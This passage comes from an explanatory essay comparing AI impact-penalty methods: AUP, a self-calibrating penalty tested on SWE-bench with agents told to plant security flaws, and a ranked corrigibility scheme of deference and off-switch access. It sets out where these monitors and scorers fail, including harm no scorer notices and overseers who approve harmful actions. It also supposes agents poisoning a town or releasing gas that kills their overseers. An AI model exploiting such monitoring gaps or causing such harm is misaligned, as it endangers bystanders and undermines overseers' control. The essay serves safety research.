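Switching from A to B makes one type worse off, as does switching from B to C, but switching from A to C makes two types worse off. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, which avoids circles but would again treat the first pair of treatments as equally good, because their recovery rates are equal. Comparing every treatment with one fixed default also avoids circles, because it gives each treatment a single score.

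### A penalty that adjusts itself

Instead of defining harm in advance, designers can collect warnings from several imperfect judges. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace its Q-values with scores from any source, such as a small language model or a fixed rule. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U(a). One of them is a cautious baseline action a₀.
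2. Each scorer i gives every proposed action a score qᵢ(a).
3. The system calculates Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)| and takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a).
4. It observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ to λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the average loss the designers will accept, and η sets how fast λ changes. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a complete failure raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015.

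Let λ₀ be the starting value of λ, and λ̄ a value high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

Only losses raise λ. Once λ reaches λ̄, the agent takes the baseline action, which causes no loss, so λ can't exceed λ̄ + η. This limits how far the total loss can exceed α × n. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 3 and η is 0.3, the average loss per action can exceed α by at most 11/n, or 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions.

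The guarantee holds in any situation the agent meets, but its assumptions are demanding. The baseline action must never cause a loss, the system must observe each loss accurately, and every other proposed action must have a penalty above zero. Overman and Bayati also prove weaker guarantees for cases where observations are noisy or delayed.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, and the quickest served as the baseline. With probability one half, they told the agent to put a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten instances of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution on how safe it looked.

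| Target rate α | Flawed solutions used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rate stayed close to or below the target, but most of this control seems to come from the safe baseline and the feedback on losses. The result doesn't show that the scorers were good at detecting flaws. Suppose the system had ignored the scorers and used the most thorough solution for a random 38% of problems and the quickest for the rest. It would have used flawed solutions about 21% of the time and solved about 18.5% of the problems, only slightly fewer than the 19.7% in the table.

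The second test used text-based games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, with five scorers for matters such as honesty and physical harm. With a 10% target, the rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game and from 30% to 8.2% in another. The agent kept about 91% of its reward in the first game and about 76% in the second.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ, in a grid world where the number of animals in the agent's way varies with the season. The two had almost the same rate of harm, about 22.5%, but the adjustable penalty earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed penalty earned 62. Both versions used auxiliary goals about harm to the animals, so the comparison tested the strength of the penalty, not whether the goals covered the victims.

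### Harm that no scorer notices

If every scorer gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, Δ is zero and the harm goes unpenalised at any λ. The guarantee excludes this case only by assuming Δ is above zero. Overman and Bayati show that λ never needs to exceed B/κ, where B is the largest advantage in utility that any action has over the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty on a harmful action. As κ approaches zero, this limit grows without bound.

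Feedback can then increase the harm. In the warehouse, raising λ led the agent to poison the town, because only the safe plan carried a penalty. If the scorers missed the poison in the same way and people observed the deaths, the update would raise λ further and make safe disposal even less attractive. If nobody observed them, λ would fall and the agent would eventually return to safe disposal.

Language models rarely give exactly equal scores, so a penalty of exactly zero may be uncommon, but a small random difference between scores gives little protection. Because the formula uses absolute values, it also penalises an action that every scorer rates as safer than the baseline.

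Controlling an average also suits catastrophes poorly. A target of 1% permits about 100 complete failures in 10,000 actions. Even a target of zero permits 11 in the numerical example above before the agent stops causing them. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring those separately.

### Ranking safety above the task

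Another option is to keep an impact penalty and add other safeguards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in order of priority. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down.

1. **Deference:** propose an action and wait for a person to approve it.
2. **Switch access:** keep the off-switch working.
3. **Truthfulness:** say only what is true.
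4. **Low impact:** minimise a penalty based on AUP.
5. **Task:** do the assigned work.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these objectives, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the others. For example, the weight on low impact must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task, where B is the largest possible task utility and c is the smallest impact penalty above zero. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, low impact must weigh more than 20 times as much as the task.

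The impact penalty allows for an agent that can't observe the whole world. It uses k auxiliary scores uᵢ and the agent's beliefs about the state of the world:

Penalty = (1/k) × Σᵢ |expected uᵢ before the action − expected uᵢ after it|

Although Nayebi presents this penalty as a form of AUP, it scores the state itself rather than what the agent could attain from it. This removes one weakness of AUP, because if one score records whether a town is standing, flattening the town changes that score from 1 to 0 even if the agent could rebuild it tomorrow. But if none of the scores concerns the town, the penalty for flattening it is still zero, and Nayebi's proofs don't require any particular choice of scores.

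Deference can prevent much of the harm that the penalty misses. The warehouse agent would have to propose emptying the drum into the water supply, and an overseer who knew about the town would refuse. An agent would also have to propose releasing a gas that kills its overseers and suppliers together, and the overseers would refuse even if the two effects on the agent's ability cancelled out. Switch access protects people's ability to stop the agent but does not directly protect bystanders.

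These safeguards depend on what the overseer knows. If neither the overseer nor the agent realises that switching off a laboratory's air filter will release a virus, the overseer may approve switching it off. Truthfulness doesn't solve this, because a true message can leave out crucial information. Nayebi includes the impact penalty partly for that reason, but the penalty helps only with effects that the auxiliary scores cover.

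Nayebi proves that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee a good result. In the proof's example, acting is worth −2 to people, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The agent obeys perfectly, but it acts and people get −2. To guarantee that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that shutting down is harmless on average and that the overseer is vigilant, meaning they refuse whenever shutting down is better in expectation, given the available information.

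The guarantee for longer tasks is more restrictive. Even in the most favourable case, raising the weights is enough only if the discount factor γ is below 1/3. Otherwise, designers must also limit the size of the rewards. The AUP experiments used γ values of 0.97 and above. Nayebi's case is based on proofs, so we don't yet know how well overseers would perform if an agent asked them to approve every action.

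### What each approach has to know

AUP was meant to limit damage without telling the agent what people value. Every method that covers more harm requires telling the agent some of what people value.

| Method | What people must supply | Harm that can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | Auxiliary goals, which may be random | Harm that leaves the agent's ability unchanged |
| Penalty on people's lost ability | A list of people, and what they want and can do | Harm to anyone missing from the list |
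| Counterfactual harm | People's utilities, a default action and a causal model | Harm that would have happened anyway |
| Causal harm | People's utilities, a default utility and a causal model with the relevant alternatives | Harm to people whom the model omits |
| Calibrated penalty | Scorers, a harmless baseline and a measure of loss after each action | Harm that no scorer notices, and failures within the accepted rate |
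| Ranked objectives | Auxiliary scores and a vigilant overseer | Harm that neither the scores nor the overseer detects |

The two definitions of harm require the most detailed knowledge in advance. Calibration requires less, because people can judge each result after it happens, but by then it may be too late to prevent harm. Ranked objectives require designers to write down almost nothing about human values, because an overseer applies those values to each proposal instead.

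A penalty must draw on some knowledge about people if it is to cover harm that doesn't affect the agent. Suppose an agent can empty either poison or a harmless dye into a river, and both spread equally far and leave the agent's own abilities unchanged. A penalty with no information about people treats the two alike, so it either prevents both or permits both. Designers can keep the penalty neutral and accept either unpenalised harm or a nearly useless agent, or they can tell the agent something about what poison does to people and why that matters.

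For catastrophes, this information can be very rough. In the poisoned town, 4,000 people each lose 10 units of value, and the agent gains 0.02. Even if the designers underestimated the value of each life a thousandfold, the total loss would still be 40, or 2,000 times the agent's gain. To prevent a mass poisoning, the designers don't have to settle disputed cases, such as whether withholding a tip is harm. But they do have to make sure that the agent's model includes the town and predicts that the poison will reach it.
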